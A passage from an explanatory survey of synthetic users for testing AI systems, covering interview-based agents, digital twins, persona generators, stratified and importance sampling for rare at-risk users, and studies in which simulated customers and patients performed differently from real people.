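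A safer public release could omit the written descriptions and the sensitive attributes that a model inferred, with the full data available only to approved researchers. The public synthetic users would be less detailed, but many tests do not require a real reviewer's religion or health. The people behind the biographies and reviews never agreed to become test users, unlike the interviewees in other studies who consented to being turned into agents.

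## Agents built from interviews: more detail about real people

Some researchers build synthetic users only from people who have agreed to it. They pay participants for hours of interviews and give a language model the full transcripts. Each agent represents one real person, so it has that person's actual combination of age, religion and opinions, and the model has less to invent.

The best-known example is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), for which Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 US adults and built an agent from each transcript. They first used GPT-4o, then repeated the analysis in November 2026 with Claude Opus 5.5. The figures below are from the later analysis unless marked otherwise.

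### The interviews and the tests

A recruitment firm recruited participants from an opt-in online panel, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and political party. Each participant first talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours. It asked 99 scripted questions, beginning with the person's life story, and an average of 82 follow-up questions. The 99 questions came from the American Voices Project, an existing interview study, so that the researchers could not tailor them to the tests that followed.

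Participants then took four kinds of test:

- 177 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances
- a personality questionnaire with 44 items
- five economic games with real money, such as choosing how much to share with a stranger
- five published social science experiments

The participants took all the tests again two weeks later. The firm counted 1,458 people who finished the first round, and 1,052 of them (72%) finished the second. To build an agent, the researchers put a person's transcript into the prompt and told the model to answer as that person.

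### Normalized accuracy

People do not always give the same answer twice. Participants repeated only 79.5% of their GSS answers after two weeks, so it would be unfair to expect an agent to match all of them. Park and colleagues therefore introduced a normalized score:

normalized accuracy = share of answers the agent matches / share the person repeats

The first version of the study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, became known for a normalized accuracy of 85%. This figure is the agents' accuracy divided by the rate at which participants reproduced their own answers when asked again, not the share of answers the agents got right. In the later analysis, the agents matched 69.4% of participants' answers and participants reproduced 79.5% of their own, which gives a normalized accuracy of 87%.

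The score exceeds 1 when agents match participants' answers more often than participants repeat them. In 2024 the agents matched 97% of answers about whether the participant's mother had worked. Their score was 1.05, which implies that participants repeated only about 92% of their own answers. The interview had asked almost the same question, so the model could look up the answer. The later analysis leaves out 27 such questions.

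A more serious limitation is that a method can score high without knowing anything about the individual. Giving everyone the most common answer in the sample would match 59.3% of answers, for a normalized accuracy of 0.75. The last column of the table therefore shows how much of the gap between 59.3% and 79.5% each method closes.

| Information about the person | Answers matched | Normalized accuracy | Distance covered |
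|---|---|---|---|
| None (most common answer) | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% | 0.75 | 2% |
| Age, race, gender and politics | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |

Demographics alone were almost useless for telling individuals apart, while an interview went halfway toward distinguishing them. Many of the synthetic populations in earlier sections start from little more than demographics.

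The 2024 version also concluded that interviews were better than surveys, with scores of 0.85 for interviews and 0.76 for surveys in a subsample of 100 people. That advantage disappeared in the later analysis, partly because the comparison changed. In 2024 the researchers hid all of a person's answers in the same category as the question they were predicting. The later analysis hid only the answer to that question, so the model had access to closely related answers.

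Neither kind of information helped the agents predict people's choices in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and surveys combined, compared with 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone. The agents too often chose whatever earned the most money. This is a concern for testing AI systems, because the games measured decisions with real consequences rather than stated opinions. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) adds that matching recorded answers is a narrow kind of accuracy and does not show that an agent would pass for the person in conversation.

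### Differences between groups

Early coverage presented the agents as fairer as well as more accurate. In Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025), Park explained that interviews include people's idiosyncrasies, so models make race-based generalizations less often. Later results are mixed. The table shows the gap in GSS accuracy, in percentage points, between the groups the agents predicted best and worst.

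| Groups defined by | Demographics only | Interview and survey | People's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 7.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Education | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

Combining interviews and surveys reduced these gaps to about the level of people's own inconsistency, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points. Interviews alone did not significantly reduce the gap by ideology, and they widened the racial gap by 1.8 points. These groups are also broad. The GSS has only three racial categories, one of which is "other", so the results provide little evidence about how well the agents represent small minorities.

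### Averages and spread

A set of agents can match many individual answers and still misrepresent the population. When the agents were built from demographics alone, their answers varied too little, with a standard deviation 70% of the participants'. Interviews and surveys raised this to 87%. The agents' politics also predicted their attitudes too well, with an average correlation of 0.38 compared with 0.26 among the participants. In the five experiments, the agents typically exaggerated the effects by a factor of 4.9, compared with 8.2 for agents built from demographics alone. A developer who tested a new warning message on them could therefore greatly overestimate its effect.

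Park and colleagues improved the results further by training a smaller open model on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions. It matched 75.2% of answers and had less distortion on most measures. However, this training requires real people's answers to the target questions, which a developer testing a new system usually lacks.

A second dataset, *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), allows similar tests with more people. The researchers surveyed 2,058 Americans in four rounds in early 2025. Each participant spent about 2.4 hours answering 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The researchers gave most of each person's answers to GPT-4.1 mini to create a "digital twin", then had it predict that person's answers to 88 held-back questions.

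The twins' accuracy was 71.7%, compared with 81.7% for people answering the same questions again, so the twins' normalized accuracy was 0.88. Random guessing scored 59.2% because the measure gives partial credit. On a five-point scale, for example, an answer one step off earns 0.75. The twins' improvement over random guessing was 56% as large as people's. A larger model, instructions to reason first and training on 500 examples all made little difference.

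The twins' averages were less reliable. The held-back questions included classic experiments that compare groups of people. Ten of the effects they tested appeared among the participants in both rounds, and the twins reproduced six of those.

The spread of the twins' answers was sometimes badly wrong. One question described a vaccine that had a 5% chance of killing the recipient but prevented a flu with a 10% chance of killing those who caught it. About 45% of people (roughly 930) refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of twins (about 80). This gap is purely response error, since every twin had a real person's attributes, and it would make the twins a poor test of how a health assistant deals with reluctant patients. The twins also judged a doctor's decision more favorably than people did. On immigration, about 45% of people supported more deportations, while 74% of twins opposed them.

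For *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), researchers later put new questions to the same participants and their twins. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), in which Columbia University's DAPLab summarizes the research, reports that across 19 subject areas the twins captured relative differences between people but struggled to predict individuals precisely. Park and colleagues confirmed a related problem in their own sample. Agents built from demographics agreed with the person 61% of the time, but agreed 75% of the time with a simulation that had no information about the person. Agents built from interviews and surveys agreed with the person 73% of the time and with that simulation 64% of the time, so they were closer to the individual than to a generic American.

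### What a transcript reveals

Details that help a model predict someone's answers can also help a stranger recognize that person. Park and colleagues found that the interviews contained explicit answers to about one in ten GSS questions and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For instance, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work, but the remark also narrows down who the participant could be.

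A small number of facts can single someone out. If each fact is true of half the population and unrelated to the others, 28 facts can distinguish 2²⁸ (about 268 million) people, roughly the number of adults in the United States. Real facts overlap, and an attacker has to know them from another source, but a two-hour life story contains far more than 28. In Wen and Li's experiments with synthetic interviews, masking names and places often failed to prevent identification.

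Collecting less would reduce the exposure and lower accuracy only slightly. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.1%. When they replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, it was 68.7%. A summary removes the person's way of speaking but may still include details that could identify them, such as a small hometown, two marriages and children who live elsewhere.

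Some tests may not need individual records. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system built without interviews or individual training records. On survey questions it had not seen, the total variation distance between simulated and real answers was 4.5 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for a statistical model based on demographics. That may be accurate enough to estimate how many people hold an opinion, but it does not show that the system could simulate one person consistently through a long conversation.

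### Consent and access

Park and colleagues worked with their university's ethics board for more than six months on the consent terms. They told participants that they would build models to simulate their behavior and might share these models with others for academic purposes only. The researchers replaced names with pseudonyms but warned that "achieving complete anonymity remains challenging" and that future models might infer more from the same data. Participants can withdraw at any time, and the team promised to honor removal requests as far as it can for 25 years.

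The original plan for sharing the agents had two tiers:

| | Open access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Academic researchers who sign an agreement | Researchers whose project the team has approved |
| Questions | Fixed surveys and experiments | The researcher's own questions |
| Results | Totals and averages for groups | Answers from individual agents |

In both tiers, researchers would send questions to a Stanford server and never receive the transcripts. Stanford HAI reported that a log would let participants see how others used their agents. By November 2026, the team had not publicly released the interviews or the agents built from them. Academics could apply for participants' survey answers, without names, and the agents' answers to the same questions.

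Statistical agencies offer a similar compromise through secure data centers. Approved researchers analyze confidential records on the agency's systems, and staff check the results before releasing them. The main difference is that an agent's answers to open questions are much harder to review than a table, which staff can check for small counts. Park and colleagues acknowledge that someone could identify a participant by asking probing questions. Someone could also manipulate an agent into making offensive statements and attribute them to the real person. On the other hand, agencies don't normally let respondents see who has used their records or withdraw them later.

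Toubia and colleagues instead published their participants' answers for anyone to download, which makes their results easy to check. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* reports that the data has been downloaded about 15,000 times. The file has no names, but it includes answers to 14 demographic questions and to questions about depression and anxiety. If someone later identifies a participant, the downloaded copies can't be withdrawn.

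Other researchers reuse information that people provided for another purpose. *InterviewSim* (2026) builds simulations from published interviews, and *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explores twins based on existing survey panel data, which is similar to the data companies collect through loyalty programs. Reusing data is much cheaper than conducting new interviews, but people who sign up for a loyalty card have not thereby agreed to become test users.

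The consent terms for Park and colleagues' agents rule out commercial use, so an AI company could not use them to test a product. The restriction also applies to Simile, a simulation company that three of the researchers founded after the initial analyses. A company would have to recruit its own panel. The original participants received $60 each for the first round and $30 for the second, or about $119,000 in total, before bonuses and the recruitment firm's fees.

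### Rare groups in a panel of a thousand

An interview panel may include few or no members of a rare group. If a group makes up one in 1,000 of the population, a random panel of 1,052 people would include about one member on average, with a 35% chance of including none. A panel of 2,058 would include about two on average, with a 13% chance of including none.

Quotas help only with the attributes they cover, and recruiters can fail to fill them. Adults without a high school diploma should have made up 10.6% of Park and colleagues' panel, or about 112 people, but the firm recruited only 24. A tester would have to count each of those 24 people 4.6 times to correct this by weighting. Toubia and colleagues' larger panel had 17 people without a diploma and four who were not US citizens.

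About 172 of the 1,052 participants were 65 or over. If 30% of them were isolated, as in the hypothetical population, about 52 agents would represent isolated older people, and a yes-or-no result for them would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

Park and colleagues conducted all the interviews and surveys in English, so their sample probably includes no isolated older people who need an interpreter. Recruiting 10,000 people in the same way would cost about $1.1 million in participant payments and would still leave this group out.

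## Persona Generators: covering rare users instead of matching proportions

A panel of one or two thousand people contains few members of small groups, and so does a synthetic population with realistic proportions. Some of the groups that matter most for safety are very small. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The company warned that these figures might change significantly. Its February update, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), gave no newer estimate. In April, Information for Practice's *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI’s mental health threat* (2026) summarized a STAT article that still used the 2025 figures.

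If a group makes up a share p of the population, n proportional draws will include none of its members with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.0007 and n = 1,000, this probability is about one half.

| Group | Share | Chance that 1,000 draws include none | Draws for a 95% chance of at least one | Draws for 100 on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 50% | 4,300 | 143,000 |
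| Users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 22% | 2,000 | 67,000 |
| Messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 90% | 30,000 | 1,000,000 |

The last row applies to a tester who samples single messages instead of users.

Even 100 users from the group provide limited evidence. If an assistant fails none of them, its true failure rate could still be about 3%, because at that rate it would pass all 100 tests about 5% of the time. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, so 0.07% is about 630,000 people, and a 3% failure rate would affect almost 19,000 of them each week. To rule out a failure rate above 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 users from the group with no failures, and finding that many would take about 4.3 million proportional draws.

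### How the generators work

In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) aim for populations that include every possible kind of user, however rare. They call this support coverage, and contrast it with density matching, which reproduces how common each kind of user is. One of their examples is a mental health chatbot, which developers should test on distrustful users with severe symptoms even if few such people exist.

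A Persona Generator is a program that writes a varied population for any topic. The researchers developed it in a loop:

1. **Write a questionnaire.** Gemini 2.5 Pro receives a short topic, such as life in a rural Japanese village in 2010. It chooses two or three axes of difference (here community cohesion, use of technology and attachment to tradition) and writes statements to rate on a five-point scale of agreement.
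2. **Write the personas.** The generator decides where each persona stands on every axis, then expands this into a full description. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model, writes the text.
3. **Collect answers.** Gemma plays each persona and answers the questionnaire, with its memory reset after every question. The average answer on each axis turns the persona into a point in a space with two or three dimensions.
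4. **Score the spread of the points.**
5. **Edit the generator's code and repeat.** AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary search system, has a language model propose changes to the code and keeps the versions that score best. It ran for 500 rounds.

The team created 50 questionnaires and reserved ten for the final test. It began with three handwritten generators, and after about 100 rounds only descendants of one remained. This generator picks positions using quasi-random numbers, which fill a space more evenly than random ones, and has the language model put each position into words. The variety therefore comes mainly from the sampling code. Without it, language models tend to produce similar, agreeable people.

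### Measures and results

The team used six measures of diversity. The main one, coverage, is the share of 10,000 points scattered at random across the space that lie within a certain distance of a persona. That distance is set so that an evenly spread population of the same size would cover at least 99% of the space. The other measures are the volume the personas enclose, the average and smallest distances between them, the size of the largest gap, and the divergence from an even spread.

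With 25 personas per questionnaire, the best generator covered over 80% of the space on the ten test questionnaires. The table shows results for 100 personas. Higher is better except in the last column.

| Method | Coverage | Volume enclosed | Average distance | Divergence from an even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Persona Generator | 59% | 0.68 | 3.07 | 26.8 |
| Prompt that asks for diversity | 52% | 0.36 | 2.35 | 20.7 |
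| Personas with invented formative memories | 42% | 0.16 | 1.54 | 27.9 |
| Random draws from NVIDIA's US personas | 31% | 0.08 | 0.90 | 35.6 |
| A name only | 23% | 0.04 | 0.74 | 41.2 |

Coverage is lower than with 25 personas because the permitted distance shrinks as the population grows.

The comparison with NVIDIA's personas favors the evolved generator, which had been given the axes the questionnaire would measure. NVIDIA designed its personas to resemble the US population, not to fill any particular space. The prompt for diversity came closer, within seven points of the evolved generator on coverage, and spread its personas more evenly. The team reported no error bars because repeating the experiments would have cost too much, so chance may explain part of the smaller differences.

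The average distance between personas also suggests that the best generator tends to produce extreme personas. On five-point scales, people spread evenly over two or three axes would be about 2.1 or 2.6 points apart on average. The evolved personas were 3.1 points apart, which implies that many of them sit near the ends of the axes. Average distance is highest when personas are spread across the corners, so a generator can score higher on this measure by producing extremes.

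The researchers also tested behavior by having personas tell jokes and role-play a dispute after a car crash. The evolved personas varied more than the baselines, but the results were noisier, and generators that scored higher on the questionnaires did not reliably produce more varied behavior. But the baseline personas stayed polite even when a distracted driver had badly damaged their car, while some evolved personas had real arguments. This is useful for testers because the models in the MatrAIx experiments failed to play rude users of an app.

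### What each approach can measure

Covering rare users is better than matching proportions for discovering failures. If a test includes no distrustful users, the tester won't find problems that only those users encounter, and a good average score would give false reassurance. Coverage also suits products that don't exist yet, because nobody knows who will use them.

Proportions are necessary for estimating how often failures happen. OpenAI tests its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations per topic, selected because they are likely to elicit bad responses, and cautions that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Its results for an October 2025 update to GPT-5 show how far the two can diverge:

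| Topic | Undesired responses in hard tests, before and after | Reduction in hard tests | Estimated reduction in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 73% → 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% → 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% → 3% | 94% | 80% |

The hard tests correctly showed that the model had improved on all three topics, but they overstated the improvement for two of them. Nobody could work out from the 8% how many real conversations still go wrong.

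### Oversampling and reweighting

Stratified sampling can serve both purposes. The tester divides the population into groups and chooses how many users to test from each. The overall failure rate is then the average of the groups' failure rates, weighted by each group's share of the real population. Survey statisticians have long used this method, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies it to the failure rates of language models.

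Suppose a tester has 1,000 synthetic users and makes 100 of them people in crisis, who are 0.07% of real users.

| Group | Real share | Users tested | Failures | Failure rate | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In crisis | 0.07% | 100 | 10 | 10% | 0.007 points |
| Everyone else | 99.93% | 900 | 9 | 1% | 0.999 points |

The weighted failure rate is 1.0%, compared with 1.9% (19 in 1,000) without weights. Oversampling raises the standard error of the weighted rate only slightly, from 0.32 percentage points with 1,000 proportional draws to 0.33. In return, the tester learns that about 10% of users in crisis receive a bad response, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 18%.

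The tester should report the failure rate for users in crisis separately, because it hardly affects the overall rate. If that rate doubled to 20%, the overall rate would rise by only 0.007 percentage points.

Oversampling reduces the number of tests needed much more when failures are confined to the rare group. If 10% of users in crisis received a dangerous response and nobody else did, the overall rate would be 0.007%. Testing 100 users in crisis would estimate that rate as precisely as testing about 159,000 users sampled in proportion to the population. However, the tester would have to know that other users were safe, which is a reason to keep testing them too.

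Importance sampling extends this idea from groups to individual cases. The tester draws cases from a distribution q that favors likely failures, then multiplies each result by p/q, where p is the real probability of that case. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) gives the theory. The method in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) learns where a language model tends to fail and concentrates its tests there. It still draws some cases from the original distribution so no single result gets an enormous weight.

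Failures can also be rare because an ordinary user only occasionally gets a bad reply by chance. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) addresses these failures by shifting computing effort toward partly written replies that seem likely to go wrong.

### Knowing the size of the group

Weighting a group requires knowing its real share of users, which is hard to measure when the group is rare. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 700 in every million users are in crisis, and a detector finds 90% of them but also flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 630 people correctly and 999 wrongly, so the group will appear to be 0.16% of users instead of 0.07%.

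In the example with 1,000 synthetic users, this mistake would raise the overall failure rate by less than 0.01 points. But it would more than double the estimated number of people in crisis who receive a bad response, which may be the figure a developer needs to decide how urgently to act.

Paglieri and colleagues argue that a population with full coverage is more flexible because a tester can resample it to match any real distribution. This is true only if someone knows that distribution. Official statistics record age and household type, but not trust in chatbots or fear of automation. The review by Batzner and colleagues showed that many researchers do not specify the population they want to represent, so they have no group sizes for weighting.

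Resampling also reduces precision. Suppose a generator spreads 100 personas evenly over five levels of distrust, while the real shares are 60%, 25%, 10%, 4% and 1%. Weighting the personas to match the real shares reduces the effective sample size to 46. With three unrelated axes distributed this way, it would be about 10. A tester who wants an accurate overall rate therefore needs many more personas, or a separate sample of ordinary users.

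### When extreme personas become caricatures

Oversampling also assumes that the synthetic members of a group behave like the real ones. There is reason to doubt this, because the descriptions of some evolved personas include their own scores. One persona, a former electrician who lost his job to automation, reports that his "AGI Threat Appraisal is sky-high at 0.91" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). Another has a score of 0.977 for trust in institutions. One of the instructions that guided the code changes was to produce opinions that a questionnaire could measure. High coverage may therefore partly reflect Gemma's ability to turn a stated score into a matching answer.

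Language models exaggerate even personas based on real people. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 synthetic respondents from participants in the European Social Survey and compared the two groups' answers to 15 attitude questions. Persona attributes explained 19% of the variation in the real participants' answers. Among the synthetic respondents, the same attributes produced 2.4 times as much variation with GPT-5-mini and 3.2 times as much with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models gave stereotypical answers for each profile, even though real people who share a profile often disagree.

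*From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) found similar exaggeration in politics. The study turned answers from a US election survey into personas, including lists of people and groups that each person loved or hated. The personas' preference for their own party over the other was 15 points too strong on a 100-point scale. Every Democratic persona called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican persona said the same of Democrats. Removing the lists corrected the 15-point error but left these judgments unchanged. Adding a nonpolitical detail, love or hatred of soccer, did not reduce the polarization, so everyday facts may not make an extreme persona more realistic.

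In a safety test, a caricature could make an assistant look better or worse than it is. A synthetic user who announces a suicide plan is easy to recognize as being in crisis, while a real person might only hint at one. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated simulated users designed to vary in suicide risk and in how openly they disclosed it. The ratings matched the intended risk level 72% of the time but the intended openness only 36.5% of the time, little better than guessing among three levels. Most mismatches were off by one level. A tester who used this method to oversample secretive users could not be sure that the simulated users were actually secretive, and weighting the results would not correct the error.

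Experts can help make simulated members of a rare group more realistic. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which tests how chatbots treat adolescents in distress, clinicians wrote the starting scenarios, and a second clinician checked the age, wording and level of risk. Clinicians then compared several models playing teenagers, without knowing which was which, and the team chose GPT-5.6 Terra. The comparison had only 24 ratings, and clinicians' impressions can't replace evidence from real teenagers. But leaving the task to a language model has risks too. *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025) cites earlier research in which model-written personas often relied on stereotypes and lacked the nuance of personas created by people.

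Testers can also measure coverage against real people instead of an abstract space. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) measures how close each real survey respondent is to the nearest synthetic one, across all of their answers. None of the language models tested covered the real respondents as well as other humans did. Under the main settings, all of the models did worse than software that drew each answer independently. Independent draws get the proportions of combinations wrong, but they produce unusual combinations that the language models tended to leave out.

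## Simulated users compared with real people

The most direct way to measure response error is to have synthetic users and real people use the same AI system, then compare the results. Several research teams did this in 2026, and some tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as returning an order.

### The same agent with simulated and human customers

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used the retail tasks from τ-Bench, a common test of customer service agents. The customer, normally played by a language model, receives written instructions, such as to return one item and exchange another. The agent must follow the shop's rules and update its database. It succeeds only if the database ends in exactly the right state and the agent's replies contain all the required information.

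The researchers first changed only the model that played the customer, keeping GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who switched customer models could therefore mistake the effect for an improvement of about nine percentage points in the agent.

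To select tasks for the comparison with people, the researchers ran each candidate task five times with GPT-4o playing both roles. They grouped the tasks by number of successes, from zero to five, and picked three from each group, for a total of 18. They recruited about 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, mostly through the online platform Prolific, and each person attempted four tasks. The US participants were either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

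The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with US participants. With simulated customers, the average on these 18 tasks is 50%, because the tasks' success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The higher figures above cover all 115 tasks, so they are not comparable. The two averages are close because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel. On tasks where the agent always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, but on tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

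To prevent such errors from canceling, the researchers calculated a calibration error:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with human and simulated customers at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. The error was 15.1 percentage points for US participants.

Some of this error may come from how the researchers selected the tasks. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so success rates on tasks chosen because they always failed would probably rise in a repeat with any customer. This doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39% as easily, although that result comes from only three tasks.

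The agent also served some groups much better than others:

| Age of US participants | Success, Standard American English | Success, AAVE | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 8.2 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 12.3 |
| 55 or over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 18.7 |
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.2 |

The overall difference remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The design cannot separate the effect of dialect from that of race, and the oldest AAVE group had only 22 people. Among participants aged 18 to 34 in the other countries, the success rate ranged from 43.5% in Kenya to 46.2% in India, and the differences between countries were not significant.

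The simulated customers had a calibration error of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. They had no assigned dialect or age, so a test that relied on them would have given one success rate for everyone and missed the disparity.

### Why real customers are harder to serve

The simulated customers were more polite than the real people and asked more questions. Their conversations also failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the agent alone for 22 of the simulated failures and 11 of the human ones, and the customer alone for 18 of the simulated failures and 28 of the human ones. A developer who studied only simulated conversations would learn a lot about the agent's mistakes but less about how it copes with customers who misunderstand or leave things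 out.

A larger study found a clearer difference in success. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people in the US attempt all 165 retail and airline tasks in τ-Bench, with three people per task. The agent was GPT-5.2, and 31 models played the customers in the simulated runs. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

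In one task, the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, and the human customer typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". In the same role, GPT-4o wrote full sentences and finished in three turns, while the person needed eight. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. The researchers discarded conversations in which a judge model classified the participant as not playing the role properly. This may have removed some of the most difficult customers, so the real gap in success may be even larger.

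Both studies relied on τ-Bench's automatic score, which often differed from the judgments of the people who had used the agent. Zhou and colleagues' participants considered the task successful in 71% of the conversations scored as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those scored as successes.

Telling a simulator to behave more realistically did not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%, but expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%. The simulator's score on a 0-to-100 index of overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The best of the 31 simulators scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

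Other studies found similar problems outside customer service. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones in 16 areas. The simulated users often failed to reproduce the communication problems that real users cause, which could make chatbots look better than they are. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports a large gap between 24 simulators and real users on coding and writing tasks. Combining simulators whose behaviors complemented each other narrowed the gap.

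The consequences are more serious in medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios. Some participants could consult one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used whatever they normally would. All participants had to choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might be responsible. The researchers then had language models play the patients in conversations with the same chatbots.

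| Who answered | Correct level of care | At least one relevant condition |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone, given the full scenario | 56.3% | 94.9% |
| Simulated patients using a chatbot | 57.3% | 60.7% |
| People using a chatbot | under 44.2% | under 34.5% |

In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the person began by giving the chatbot incomplete information, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. People also overlooked correct suggestions. The simulated patients had fewer of these difficulties, so a test that used them would have overestimated how much the chatbots helped. The chatbots date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

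### Simulated people who are too alike

A simulated population can also lack variety even if each person in it seems plausible. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, call this persona collapse. They built 1,144 profiles with 26 attributes each, including age, politics and hobbies, and had eight models complete a 44-item personality questionnaire as each person. They compared the results with the answers of the 2,058 Americans whom Toubia and colleagues had surveyed, using three measures:

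- **Coverage** is the share of real people who have at least one simulated person nearby, where "nearby" depends on how close other real people are.
- **Clustering** is about 0.5 when people are scattered at random and approaches 1 when they form tight groups.
- **Complexity** estimates in how many independent ways people differ from others with similar answers.

| Respondents | Coverage | Clustering | Complexity |
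|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

The last two models were trained for role-play. CoSER-Llama-8B chose the neutral midpoint for 84% of its answers. MiniMax-M2-Her gave varied answers, but mostly in combinations unlike those of the real respondents. Increasing the number of profiles from 50 to 1,100 hardly improved coverage for any model, so adding more is unlikely to solve the problem.

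Models that followed their profiles closely instead exaggerated the difference between people with high and low levels of a trait. With Qwen3-32B, the two groups' averages were 13.7 within-group standard deviations apart. If real people's scores followed a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds would be only about four apart. Simulated answers can therefore be too similar within a group as well as too different between groups.

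These results come mostly from small open models, and the study did not include GPT, Claude or Gemini. But the MatrAIx trials showed that more capable models can have the same problem.

In *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, Özkan (2026) tested whether realistic simulated individuals together form a realistic population. Each individual's profile came from one of 2,414 real respondents to a survey of values in Turkey, so its attributes occurred together in a real person. In each of 20 trials, a model played 40 of these people separately, choosing one option for each in an everyday scenario. Özkan also asked the model directly what share of the population would choose each option.

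| Measure | Direct estimate | 40 people simulated separately |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing the most popular option | 36% | 69% |
| Entropy (higher means more variety) | 1.46 | 0.77 |

An entropy of 1.46 corresponds to about four equally popular options, and 0.77 to about two. The total variation distance between the two sets of choices was 0.44. The simulated people converged most in scenarios where one option was the sensible choice.

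Both columns came from a language model, so this comparison doesn't show which one is closer to the truth. An election test offers better evidence because the real result is known. The largest party won 42.6% of the real vote but 88.0% of the vote among the separately simulated people. The model's direct estimate was much closer, with a total variation distance of 0.05, although Özkan attributes this to the model remembering the result.

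Özkan proposes first asking a model for the whole distribution of answers, then assigning answers to individuals to fit their profiles. Asking for distributions brought three models 7 to 10 points closer to real survey answers on a 100-point scale. But it overcorrected the lack of variety in simulated answers, raising their standard deviation from about half the human value to around 1.3 times the human value. The method also works only when the possible answers are known in advance, so a tester who needs a whole conversation about medicines still has to have a model act out each person.

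### Why correct attributes are not enough

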